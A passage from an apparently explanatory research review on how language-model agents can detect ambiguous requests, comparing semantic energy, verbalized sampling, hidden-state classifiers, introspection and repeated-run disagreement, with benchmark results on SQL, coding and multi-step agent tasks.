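$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} -z_{i,t},$$

where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in sample $i$ and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its $t$-th token. Larger logits mean lower energy, which the method treats as lower uncertainty.

Ma and colleagues tested two models on English and Chinese factual questions. Where all the samples agreed, semantic energy predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67. Semantic entropy scored 0.50 because it is the same for all such questions. Liu obtained 0.60 on similar questions using the average entropy of the token probabilities, which can be computed from a single answer.

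Neither score is likely to detect a strong default. A 30-day limit for log files is very familiar to the model, so a plan that uses it should have large logits and low energy. Semantic energy could do better when the whole subject is unfamiliar, but a private meaning of an ordinary word such as "old" would not affect the logits. Semantic energy also needs raw logits, which commercial interfaces seldom provide.

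### Asking for several interpretations

If the model knows an alternative but almost never acts on it, a different prompt may bring it out. Asking for a single interpretation doesn't seem to be enough. When Mehta had agents state their understanding of the bug and their strategy before editing any code, Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. An agent can follow this instruction by writing down the interpretation it already preferred.

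Verbalized sampling asks a model for several responses and their probabilities in one prompt. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, this works because a narrowed model gives the most typical response to whatever prompt it receives. If a user asks for a joke about coffee five times, the model may give the same joke each time. If the user asks once for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a varied list. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompting and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety, and more capable models benefited more.

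Models seem to describe a range of possibilities better than they sample from it, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests. One of its test prompts tells the model that it produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target distribution.

For request A, the agent could prompt its model for five possible meanings of "old", with a probability for each. This can work even when a strong default or post-training makes the samples agree, because the model has still learned the other meanings. But it can't produce an interpretation the model never learned.

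Verbalized sampling was tested on tasks ranging from stories to random numbers, but not on ambiguous instructions. Having the model state probabilities may also be unnecessary, since doing so brought little or no gain in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*.

Another option is to prompt the model only for responses below a given probability, such as 5%. This targets interpretations ordinary sampling misses. It will also produce more interpretations that no user would intend, and the agent still has to decide which ones to ask the user about.

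### Reading hidden states

A model's hidden states may contain signs of uncertainty that don't affect its answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) compares four places to look for uncertainty: the updates each network component makes to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the sampled answers. In one example, a small model's answers to a mathematics question all give the same wrong result, but its hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

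The network computes these four things in order, each from the one before, so information lost at one stage can't reappear later. Liang and colleagues conclude from this that if two cases look the same at one stage but differ in the quantity we want to know, no method that reads only that stage or a later one can recover the quantity. Hidden states might therefore reveal an ambiguous request even when all ten plans are identical.

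In practice, the gain for predicting errors was small. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on features from each stage, adding earlier stages one at a time. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

| Information available to the classifier | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
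| Adding token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Adding hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Adding component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

TriviaQA and PopQA are sets of open factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. Classifiers that use hidden states helped most with the model's confident errors, which sampling misses. But these classifiers learned to recognize wrong answers. To find ambiguous goals, a classifier has to learn from examples of ambiguous requests.

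### Ambiguous medical questions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, trained such a classifier for medical questions. They had a language model rewrite clear exam questions so that they were vague, left out important details or contradicted themselves. Human reviewers agreed more than 95% of the time that the new versions were ambiguous, fluent and on the same topic. The classifier reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, and computes

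$$\hat{u} = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

where $a$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned from 960 questions, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The system asks for clarification if the score is above 0.5.

Across four models and three sets of questions, the classifier detected the ambiguous versions with an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00. Semantic entropy scored between 0.45 and 0.62. On one model, the classifier took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 10.4 for semantic entropy.

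These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on real requests. A language model wrote every ambiguous question in the test, while the clear ones all came from an exam, so the classifier could have learned to recognize the style or length of the rewritten questions. On AmbigQA, where people had labelled questions as ambiguous or clear, the hidden-state classifiers of Staliūnaitė and colleagues reached only 0.71 to 0.73. A fairer test would also have a language model rewrite the clear questions without making them ambiguous.

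In one example from outside the benchmark, a user asked how to treat an itchy red rash on their arm. The classifier gave the question a score of 0.82, which fell to 0.39 once the user added that the rash had appeared the day before, after they tried a new lotion. This suggests that the classifier responds to missing details as well as to style.

Liu and colleagues also measured the benefit of clarification by replacing each question that the classifier flagged with its original clear version. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.48 percentage points. But every question in this experiment was ambiguous, so a system that flagged everything would have done about as well. The result supports asking for missing details, but doesn't show that the classifier avoids unnecessary clarifying questions.

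A hidden-state classifier may help with all three causes of consistent misinterpretation. It can learn that a word like "old" is often vague, even if the model would always choose 30 days and has never seen the user's own definition. It will probably miss a private meaning of a phrase that looks precise, since Liu and colleagues' classifier judges only the wording of the question. The agent needs access to the model's internal states, which commercial interfaces usually don't provide.

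### What only the user knows

Suppose that two users send the same request from identical folders. One means 30 days, and the other means 90. The model computes the same hidden states for both, so no detector can tell the two users apart. With $C$ for the interpretation the user has in mind, $X$ for everything the agent can read, $h$ for the hidden states and $Y$ for the sampled plans,

$$I(C;Y) \le I(C;h) \le I(C;X).$$

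The hidden states and the plans can't contain more information about the user's intention than the agent's input does. If 60% of the users who would produce exactly this input mean 30 days, the agent's best guess will be right 60% of the time. More samples, better prompts or additional models can't improve on that. The agent may still be able to estimate the 60%, because that figure depends only on the input. With a good estimate, it could tell that a question is worthwhile, but not what the user will reply.

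Asking questions helps only if the agent chooses them well and uses the replies. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a system trained by reinforcement learning asked eight users with different preferences the same three questions in the same order. The first question had to be the same if the system knew nothing about the users, but the second and third should have depended on each user's earlier replies. Only one of the eight users had a listed preference that matched any of the questions.

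An agent can also look for more information before asking the user. A configuration file might specify how long to keep log files, or a record of the user's last cleanup might show a 90-day limit. But if the agent investigates only when its plans disagree, it won't check either source when ten plans all use a 30-day limit.

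## Comparing samples versus asking the model what is unclear

An agent can also give its model the request and ask which parts are unclear, a method called introspection. This can reveal that "old" is vague in a single call, without generating ten plans. It can work even when every plan would use a 30-day limit, because the model only has to identify "old" as a word with no fixed meaning.

Asking a model for a yes or no on whether a question is ambiguous doesn't work well, at least with small models. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with three models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, and also computed semantic entropy from ten samples. On two sets of text questions, asking directly had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 and semantic entropy had one of 0.49 to 0.56, so neither was much better than chance. But an agent can also ask its model to list the ambiguities,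 which gives it something specific to ask the user about.

### Four detectors on database requests

*Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* (Liu and Erdelt, 2026) compares introspection and sampling on 300 tasks from BIRD-Interact, a benchmark in which an agent turns a request into a database query and can question a simulated user. Of the 1,550 annotated ambiguities in these tasks, 826 concern the user's intent, such as what "top" or "recent" means. Another 459 are choices that come up in writing the SQL, such as how to treat missing values. The remaining 265 exist because the benchmark hides a definition from the agent.

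All four detectors produce a list of questions for the user, and all use the same instruction to list every ambiguity the model can identify:

- **One introspection.** The model reads the request, the database structure and some background notes, and writes its questions in one call.
- **Ten introspections.** The model does this ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and one more call removes duplicate questions.
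- **Ten queries from one call.** The model writes ten different interpretations as SQL in a single response. A second call compares them and writes the questions.
- **Ten separate queries.** The model writes ten independent queries at a temperature of 0.7, and an eleventh call compares them.

The two sampling detectors use a model to read the queries and describe how they differ, instead of computing a score such as semantic entropy. They therefore also depend partly on the model's judgement of what is unclear.

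A separate model then checks whether each question matches an annotated ambiguity. The table gives recall in percent, averaged over three open-weight models (GLM-4.5-Air, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B). The first four rows cover ambiguities of intent, and the last four cover choices made in the SQL.

| What is unclear | Cases | One introspection | Ten introspections | Ten queries from one call | Ten separate queries |
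|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation or ranking criterion | 171 | 92 | 95 | 82 | 84 |
| Which table or column is meant | 157 | 86 | 92 | 71 | 74 |
| Vague wording | 111 | 90 | 93 | 85 | 85 |
| Link to a defined concept | 368 | 89 | 94 | 91 | 87 |
| Sort order | 130 | 63 | 74 | 48 | 48 |
| Missing values | 108 | 20 | 34 | 34 | 38 |
| Join type | 69 | 29 | 42 | 59 | 64 |
| Rounding | 115 | 7 | 17 | 8 | 12 |

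For most types of ambiguity about intent, asking the model once what was unclear found more cases than either sampling detector. But sampling was about twice as good at finding unclear join types. A join combines rows from two tables, and its type determines whether the result keeps rows that have no match. Few users would mention this, and a model reading the request has little reason to think of it. To write the SQL, though, the model has to pick a type, and it may pick different ones in different samples.

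In one task, the user asks for a function that returns a vehicle's "completion status" from its distance information. Introspection with GLM-4.5-Air led to a question about the format of the result, such as a percentage or a description. The sampled queries divided the distance covered by the total distance, and only some guarded against a total of zero. Comparing them led instead to a question about what the function should do when the total is zero. Under the full specification, which the agent couldn't see, it should return an empty value.

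The division between wording and code isn't strict. Sort order is a choice made in the SQL, but introspection found it more often than sampling did, perhaps because a request to rank or list things makes a missing order easy to notice. Across all the SQL choices, average recall was only slightly higher for sampling (34% for ten queries from one call and 37% for ten separate queries) than for one introspection (30%).

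### Combining the two lists

Liu and Erdelt recommend pooling the questions from one introspection and ten queries from one call, which takes three calls in total. The combination's recall was 70%, 72% and 66% on the three open-weight models, 6.4 to 8.7 points above the better method alone. On Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a commercial model, the gain was 4.8 points. Ten introspections took eleven calls and still found less than the combination.

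Part of this gain comes from asking more questions. The combined list has 12 to 17 questions per task, compared with 6 to 8 from a single introspection. Based on the results for each kind of ambiguity, slightly less than half of the improvement over introspection alone came from SQL choices. Most of the rest came from ambiguities of intent, which introspection usually finds more often than sampling does. A second introspection might therefore have found many of them too.

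The benchmark's requests are ambiguous by design, so although 90% to 97% of the combined questions concerned a real ambiguity, the results also don't show how either method performs on clear requests. Both methods are likely to raise false alarms on those. A model asked for ten interpretations will usually supply ten, and when Yang and colleagues asked models directly, precision was only about 50%.

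### Disagreements that never became questions

Every detector missed most of the ambiguities about rounding. The samples were only part of the cause. In 44% of the tasks with such an ambiguity, the sampled queries visibly disagreed about rounding. But in 87% of the misses on those tasks, the model that compared the queries wrote no question about rounding. Liu and Erdelt suggest that it treated the difference as cosmetic. Comparing the query results exactly would have caught these disagreements, but it would also have flagged every harmless difference in decimal places. In many of the other tasks, none of the queries rounded anything, so there was no disagreement to find.

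Grouping the queries before the model read them had no consistent effect on recall. In the standard setup, a program parsed the ten queries, clustered them by structure, and showed the model one from each cluster with a summary of the differences. When Liu and Erdelt showed the model the raw queries instead, the change in recall ranged from −0.9 to +2.9 points. A capable model can evidently spot the differences among ten short queries by itself.

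### Can introspection predict the samples?

If a model could accurately describe the range of answers it would give, sampling would be unnecessary. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested this on factual questions with 16 models. They asked each model to summarize its possible answers and measured how well the summary matched 50 sampled answers. The summaries did not consistently match the samples better than the model's single most likely answer did. On 36% of the questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summary offered several answers even though its samples all agreed. Nearly all the models wrote more faithful summaries when they were first shown 10 or 20 of their own samples.

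What the model says is unclear may not match how its sampled plans differ, so asking it can't replace measuring those differences. The mismatch can still be useful when a goal is ambiguous, because the model may mention an interpretation that none of its plans follow.

Showing a model its own samples creates another risk. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that models sometimes invent an ambiguity to explain variation that comes from made-up facts. An agent that showed its model the ten programs for request B might get a question about the specification when the programs differ because of a bug. Specifying one interpretation and sampling again would expose the mistake.

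### Effect on the final answer

Finding more ambiguities is useful only if the agent then does better work. Liu and Erdelt gave the detectors' questions to an agent as hints and let it ask the simulated user at most three questions. The table shows the benchmark's score out of 100, weighted 70% on the original request and 30% on a follow-up.

| Model | No hints | Introspection | Introspection and sampling |
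|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 13.0 | 20.4 | 20.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.9 | 24.6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 24.3 | 26.4 | 27.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came from introspection. The benchmark labels every ambiguity about SQL choices as non-critical, and its scoring compares query results, which are often the same whatever the agent chooses. The small budget also kept many extra questions from reaching the user. A real user might care much more about these choices. For example, a sales report that silently drops customers with no orders could lead to a bad decision.

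Sampling helped more when the task was to cover every interpretation. On 1,149 ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA, a plain prompt produced queries for all valid interpretations 2.5% of the time. Introspection raised this to 7.2%, and adding ten queries from one call raised it to 13.4%. But the average number of distinct queries grew from 2.0 to 6.9 and precision fell from 45% to 21%, so an agent that offered the user all of these queries as options would be offering mostly wrong ones.

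A newer experiment is less favourable to sampling. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent that could explore a database and question a simulated user. In one version, the agent wrote a second query before submitting its first, and went back to asking questions if the two disagreed. In another, it listed and ranked its questions before asking any. The table gives the percentage of annotated ambiguities that the agent asked about.

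| Method | BIRD-Lite | BIRD-Full | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides freely when to ask | 73.9 | 68.6 | 87.4 |
| Second query as a check | 73.7 | 69.9 | 87.9 |
| Questions planned in advance | 80.8 | 78.8 | 93.2 |

Comparing two queries is a very weak test for disagreement. If a model chooses one interpretation 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two samples will differ only 32% of the time. Li and colleagues also left out ambiguities about SQL choices, where sampling has its main advantage. The result is good evidence against relying on one extra sample, but it provides little evidence about how well ten would work.

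Their agent also failed to ask about everything it had identified as unclear. On BIRD-Lite it planned an average of 4.1 questions but asked only 3.3, because after a few replies it often went straight to writing the query. When the software required it to ask or explicitly drop each planned question before submitting, recall rose from 80.8% to 87.5%.

### Separate scores for the action and the request

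An agent can also use introspection at every step of a task. In Matsnev's proposed method, the model writes two numbers each time it acts. Action confidence is its estimate that the action will make progress, given its current understanding of the goal. Request uncertainty is 0 if the goal is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent has to ask for clarification if request uncertainty is at least 0.5.

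Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, about half of which lacked a detail such as the colour of a product or the object to move. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for deciding when to ask. The comparison agent reports only one confidence score and keeps a record of its earlier scores.

| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
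|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Separating the two scores helped in nine of the ten comparisons, but the absolute results are still poor. An agent that asked about every task would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of about 0.67. The new method's average F1 is well below this on shopping tasks and about the same on household tasks. F1 doesn't count the clear requests an agent correctly leaves alone, so accuracy is a fairer measure here. The method's accuracy averaged 68% on household tasks but only 49% on shopping tasks, which is about chance.

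The number a model writes for request uncertainty is also hard to use as a probability. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of underspecified household tasks that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%. Writing the extra assessments may take some effort away from the task. Average success across all benchmarks was 28.6% for the simplest method, 27.8% with a record of past confidence, and 27.0% with both scores.

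Matsnev did not test sampling and rejects it because it needs too many model calls. An agent that draws $N$ samples at each of $T$ steps needs $N \times T$ calls, so ten samples at each of 20 steps would take 200 calls instead of 20. This is a strong reason not to sample at every step, but an agent could check for an ambiguous goal once, before its first action. Drafting ten short plans then would add ten calls, or two with the method that asks for ten versions at once. The plans would be less detailed than complete runs, because the agent wouldn't yet have seen most of the environment.

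### Ambiguities that models fail to name

Asking a model what is unclear reveals only the gaps it mentions. To study what models leave out, *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems. At every turn, the model had to either ask one question or write the program.

Models did best when the missing detail was a concrete value. Three of the five models tested without extended reasoning asked about every case of missing numerical precision, and the same three asked about two thirds of the missing units. They did much worse on details of how a program should behave:

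- **Comparison rules**, such as how to break a tie. No model asked about more than 12.5% of these.
- **Collection semantics**, such as which items count as members of a set and how the set changes. The best result was 16.7%.
- **Order of operations**, such as whether updates happen one at a time or all at once. Three of the five models never asked.

For some types, these percentages may rest on only a few examples, so the exact values matter less than the large gap. The result for numerical precision seems to contradict the SQL experiment, in which models hardly ever asked about rounding. The results probably differ because a programming contest rejects an answer with the wrong precision, which makes the detail obviously important, while a database user can usually read a number with too many decimal places.

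Models also stopped asking too early. The problems required 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. When a problem lacked two details, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. Claude asked slightly fewer questions with extended reasoning than without it.

In some of these failures, the model can recognize the ambiguity but doesn't ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether each one was ambiguous, but they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases when told to answer the same questions. An agent should therefore ask the model what is unclear in a separate step, with its own prompt, instead of expecting it to raise problems while it works. This step will cause false alarms,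 because most of the models were worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones.

A model may also correctly flag a request as ambiguous but point to the wrong part of it. Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the BigCodeBench requirements into which Yang and colleagues had inserted an ambiguous word, but in 70% of them it didn't identify the ambiguous passage. If the model then asks about some other part of the request, the user may answer correctly and still receive the wrong program.

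Unstated restrictions are even harder to detect. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, context or constraints in 48 computer tasks and ran five recent models, including GPT-5.6, in four agent programs. Unclear constraints lowered the completion rate by only 2 percentage points but lowered the share of runs that respected the constraints by 73 points. Agents seldom asked when a reply would have prevented a violation. If the user in request A has to keep all payment logs for an audit but doesn't say so, the wording has no vague term for the model to find by introspection, and all ten plans may delete those logs.

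### When both are worth the cost

In Liu and Erdelt's experiments, asking the model once what was unclear used about 10,000 tokens per task, mostly for the database description. Also generating ten queries in a single call brought the total to about 23,000. Generating ten queries in separate calls used about 101,000 tokens without revealing noticeably more ambiguities, so an agent that only needs a list of possible ambiguities has little reason to use independent samples. It does need them to estimate how likely the model is to choose each interpretation.

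Introspection should come first, since it takes the least computation and accounted for nearly all of the measured improvement in task success. Adding candidate plans makes sense when a plan has to settle many details that the user didn't mention and a wrong choice would do serious harm, as with deleting files. For request A, introspection would probably flag the word "old", and comparing plans might show that only some of them search subfolders. Answering a short factual question involves few hidden choices, so comparing candidates would add much less.

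The agent can also use execution to filter the ambiguities it finds through introspection. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) describes a system in which a model lists interpretations of a database request, turns each into a query, and runs the queries. The system asks the user only if the results differ, and bases its question on the difference. This removes many pointless questions, including those about two wordings of the same interpretation. But it can also remove a question that will matter once the data changes.

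## Disagreement between runs on long tasks

An agent can draft ten database queries in a single call because each query is short and complete. But many agent tasks take dozens of steps, and each step depends on what the earlier ones found. A candidate plan for such a task is a whole run of searching, reading, editing and checking until the agent decides it has finished. To compare ten of these plans, the agent has to do all or most of the task ten times.

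### What changes over many steps

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes, and longer tasks give them more chances to diverge. If two runs choose the same action 90% of the time at each step, they have only a 12% chance of matching for 20 steps in a row. Researchers at Princeton found that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order.

Differences in the steps that runs take are also a poor guide to differences in their results. When Mehta had four models fix Python bugs five times each, variation in the number of steps correlated only weakly (0.14) with variation in the commands, and not at all with variation in the patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the most consistent number of steps but produced the least similar patches.

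Some agents vary their routes more than others. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, scored how similar an agent's repeated attempts at a coding task were, using features such as the number of steps and the share spent on editing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.81 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.56, although their success rates were similar (43% and 38%). A developer who used route differences as a warning would therefore need a separate threshold for each agent, and comparing end states instead would avoid much of this problem.

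An early choice often settles many later ones. Suppose a run decides at its third step that "old" means over 30 days. It then lists the files over that limit, archives them, deletes them and reports how much space it freed. A run that chose 90 days may differ at every step from the third onwards, but the two runs disagree only about what "old" means. In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues describe errors that spread in the same way, from an early step to an incorrect patch.

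The agent could save a copy of the environment just before the choice and sample only the next step. Ten full runs of 20 steps take 200 steps, while two shared steps and ten versions of the third take 12. But the agent has to know where the choice will come, and it may already have made that choice in the shared steps. If the first step is a search for files over 30 days old, every branch after it will probably inherit that limit.

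Tools also change the environment. If ten runs of request A share one folder, a run with a 30-day limit leaves nothing for a later run with a 90-day limit to delete. Both runs end with the same files in the folder, so they seem to agree. Each run therefore needs its own copy of the environment. An agent can copy a folder or a test database, but it can't safely send ten versions of an email to a real customer.

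Repeated runs also cost more on long tasks. A run of a question-answering agent costs a few cents, but one attempt at a Python bug with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost Mehta $3.26 on average, so ten attempts would cost about $33. With GPT-5, which took a fifth as many steps, ten attempts would cost about $6.

### Ten runs on each question

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta tested how well disagreement between whole runs predicts failure. The agent answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from more than one passage. It had tools to search for article titles, fetch an article's text and submit an answer. Four models each ran ten times on every question at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

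| Model | Accuracy | Distinct action sequences per question | Accuracy with one or two sequences | Accuracy with four or more | AUROC for detecting failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |

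Every model was more accurate on questions where its runs followed few distinct sequences. The last column shows how well the best measure of disagreement predicted that the most common answer was wrong. Mehta picked the best measure for each model on the same 200 questions, so these figures are probably a little too high. For every model except Gemini, the best measure was the entropy of the final answers rather than the number of distinct sequences.

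Disagreement between runs predicted failure better than the model's stated confidence did. After each run, Mehta had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 100. On 100 questions with five runs each, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.65 for Claude, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama, compared with 0.52, 0.55 and 0.48 for stated confidence. Combining the two signals did not help.

Much of the link between disagreement and error comes from the difficulty of the questions. Mehta measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all the models. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the number of routes and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta explains that Claude answered most questions correctly and consistently, which left too little variation to measure.

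This doesn't matter if disagreement is used only to detect wrong answers, because an agent can't look up the difficulty of a new question anyway. But disagreement caused by difficulty is the kind in request B, and asking the user a question won't resolve it. Mehta did not choose the HotpotQA questions for ambiguity or label any of them as ambiguous, so the AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78 measures how well disagreement predicts wrong answers. It doesn't show how often disagreement would reveal an ambiguous goal.

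On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the runs followed only one or two routes and the majority answer was wrong. These questions accounted for 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25% of Llama's. Disagreement between runs was therefore least likely to reveal the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate model.

Some of these answers were right. The automatic marking rejected "Pasek and Paul", for example, because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". Mehta estimates that this happened in about 30% of the consistently wrong cases among the hardest questions. Excluding these cases would lower the average across the four models from 8.4% to about 6.4%.

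Voting does little to correct errors that recur across runs. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy on the questions answered to between 87% and 88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

### Where the runs diverge

Llama's runs diverged by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right on 71.7% of the questions where its runs diverged early and 85.8% where they diverged late. Mehta concludes that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run.

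Agreement among the ten runs at the second step predicted errors poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Stopping the runs there to compare them would save a great deal of money, but it doesn't work for predicting errors. An early comparison might do better on an ambiguous goal if the agent has to choose a meaning of "old" before doing anything else, but HotpotQA has no such questions to test this.

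Runs can also diverge without any deliberate randomness. In a smaller test with 20 questions, Llama averaged 2.3 distinct routes in five runs at temperature 0, and GPT-5 averaged 1.4. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that people have checked. An agent's measured success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted, and substantial variation remained at temperature 0.

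Runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to whether the request is clear. Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, because the service didn't fully apply the temperature until Mehta also changed a second sampling setting. An agent could have mistaken this effect of the interface for evidence of a clear request.

### Removing details from solvable tasks

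Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to the problem of ambiguous goals in *LHAW*, a Scale AI project. They start with tasks that agents can at least partly do. A language model picks out details of the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context, then rewrites the request without one or two of them. In one task, an agent has to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The altered request still names both files and the spreadsheet to create, but no longer mentions the calculation.

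An agent then attempts each altered request three times. The end state of a run is the list of checkpoints it passed and failed, and Pu and colleagues use these end states to sort the requests into four classes. The table gives the counts for 233 altered requests from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent.

| Class | What happened in the three runs | Requests |
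|---|---|---|
| Benign | At least one run succeeded and all the end states matched, so every run succeeded | 15 |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeded, but the end states differed | 54 |
| Outcome-critical | No run succeeded | 146 |
| New task | No run succeeded, all the end states matched, and a language model judged that the runs did what the altered request asked | 18 |

These counts don't show how often disagreement would have exposed the missing detail. The runs must have disagreed only on the divergent requests. Requests are classed as outcome-critical based on failure alone, so the three runs on each may have failed in different ways or all in the same way. The runs therefore disagreed on at least 54 of the 233 requests (23%) and at most 200 (86%). Repeated failure is common in Mehta's bug-fixing experiment too. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of GPT-5's runs submitted patches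 that failed the tests, but the failures alone don't show whether the runs made the same mistake or different ones.

Runs with the same checkpoint results can also have different outcomes. If the user in request A meant 30 days, a run that used 90 days and a run that kept only the newest file may both fail the same checkpoint, so they would count as agreeing even though they deleted different files. An agent with a new request has no checkpoints, because they come from someone who already knows the right result.

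Some failures are also unrelated to the missing detail. Pu and colleagues later tested five models, which solved only 45% to 63% of the tasks behind the outcome-critical requests even with complete instructions and three attempts. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will fail all three attempts about a third of the time.

Pu and colleagues discard the new tasks because the altered request makes sense by itself. In their example, a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request to find all users. Discarding such tasks is reasonable for a benchmark, since nobody could blame the agent for returning everyone. But a real user might have an age range in mind and forget to mention it. Every run would then return the same wrong list, a consistent misinterpretation.

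Vague wording did more harm than missing details. When Pu and colleagues replaced details with vague phrases instead of deleting them, the number of outcome-critical requests rose from 146 to 173 and the number of benign ones fell from 15 to 5, while the total stayed about the same. They suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads an agent to make a confident assumption, while an obvious gap may prompt it to look for what is missing. The word "old" in request A is vague in the same way.

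### How often agents asked

Pu and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the complete request. They built their final benchmark from 285 altered requests: 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many kinds of tools; 85 from TheAgentCompany; and 100 from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The table shows the share of runs in which each agent asked a question, then its success rate without the tool and with it. A request counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

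| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | asked in 73%; 47% → 78% | asked in 48%; 32% → 39% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | asked in 73%; 39% → 71% | asked in 79%; 29% → 35% | asked in 11%; 79% → 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | asked in 97%; 42% → 74% | asked in 87%; 34% → 40% | asked in 81%; 69% → 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | asked in 63%; 46% → 72% | asked in 18%; 32% → 37% | asked in 12%; 69% → 73% |
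| Gemini 3 Flash | asked in 50%; 44% → 65% | asked in 32%; 32% → 36% | asked in 0%; 73% → 72% |

The agents' instructions warned that the task might be missing critical information. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 79% of its runs on one benchmark but only 11% on another. The gains were largest on MCP-Atlas, where the models solved at least 87% of the original tasks and missing information was the main obstacle.

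The results on MCP-Atlas also show which requests benefited. These are averages over the five models.

| Class | Complete request | Detail removed | Detail removed, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| Benign | 97% | 94% | 94% |

Most of the gain came from requests on which every earlier run had failed, and the gain was small where the runs had diverged. But the scoring leaves out much of the benefit of asking when runs diverge, so this result is weaker evidence against using disagreement as a reason to ask than it seems. Suppose an agent picks the right meaning of "old" in a third of its runs. At least one of three runs then succeeds 70% of the time, so a question can add at most 30 percentage points to the score. A real user gets only one run, so a good question raises their chance of success from 33% to nearly 100%.

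The agents asked fewer questions when the user seemed busy. In 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user who was waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It asked most often about outcome-critical requests with the waiting user (0.99 times per run) and least often about benign requests with the busy one (0.22). So how often it asked depended partly on how important the missing detail was, although it never compared runs.

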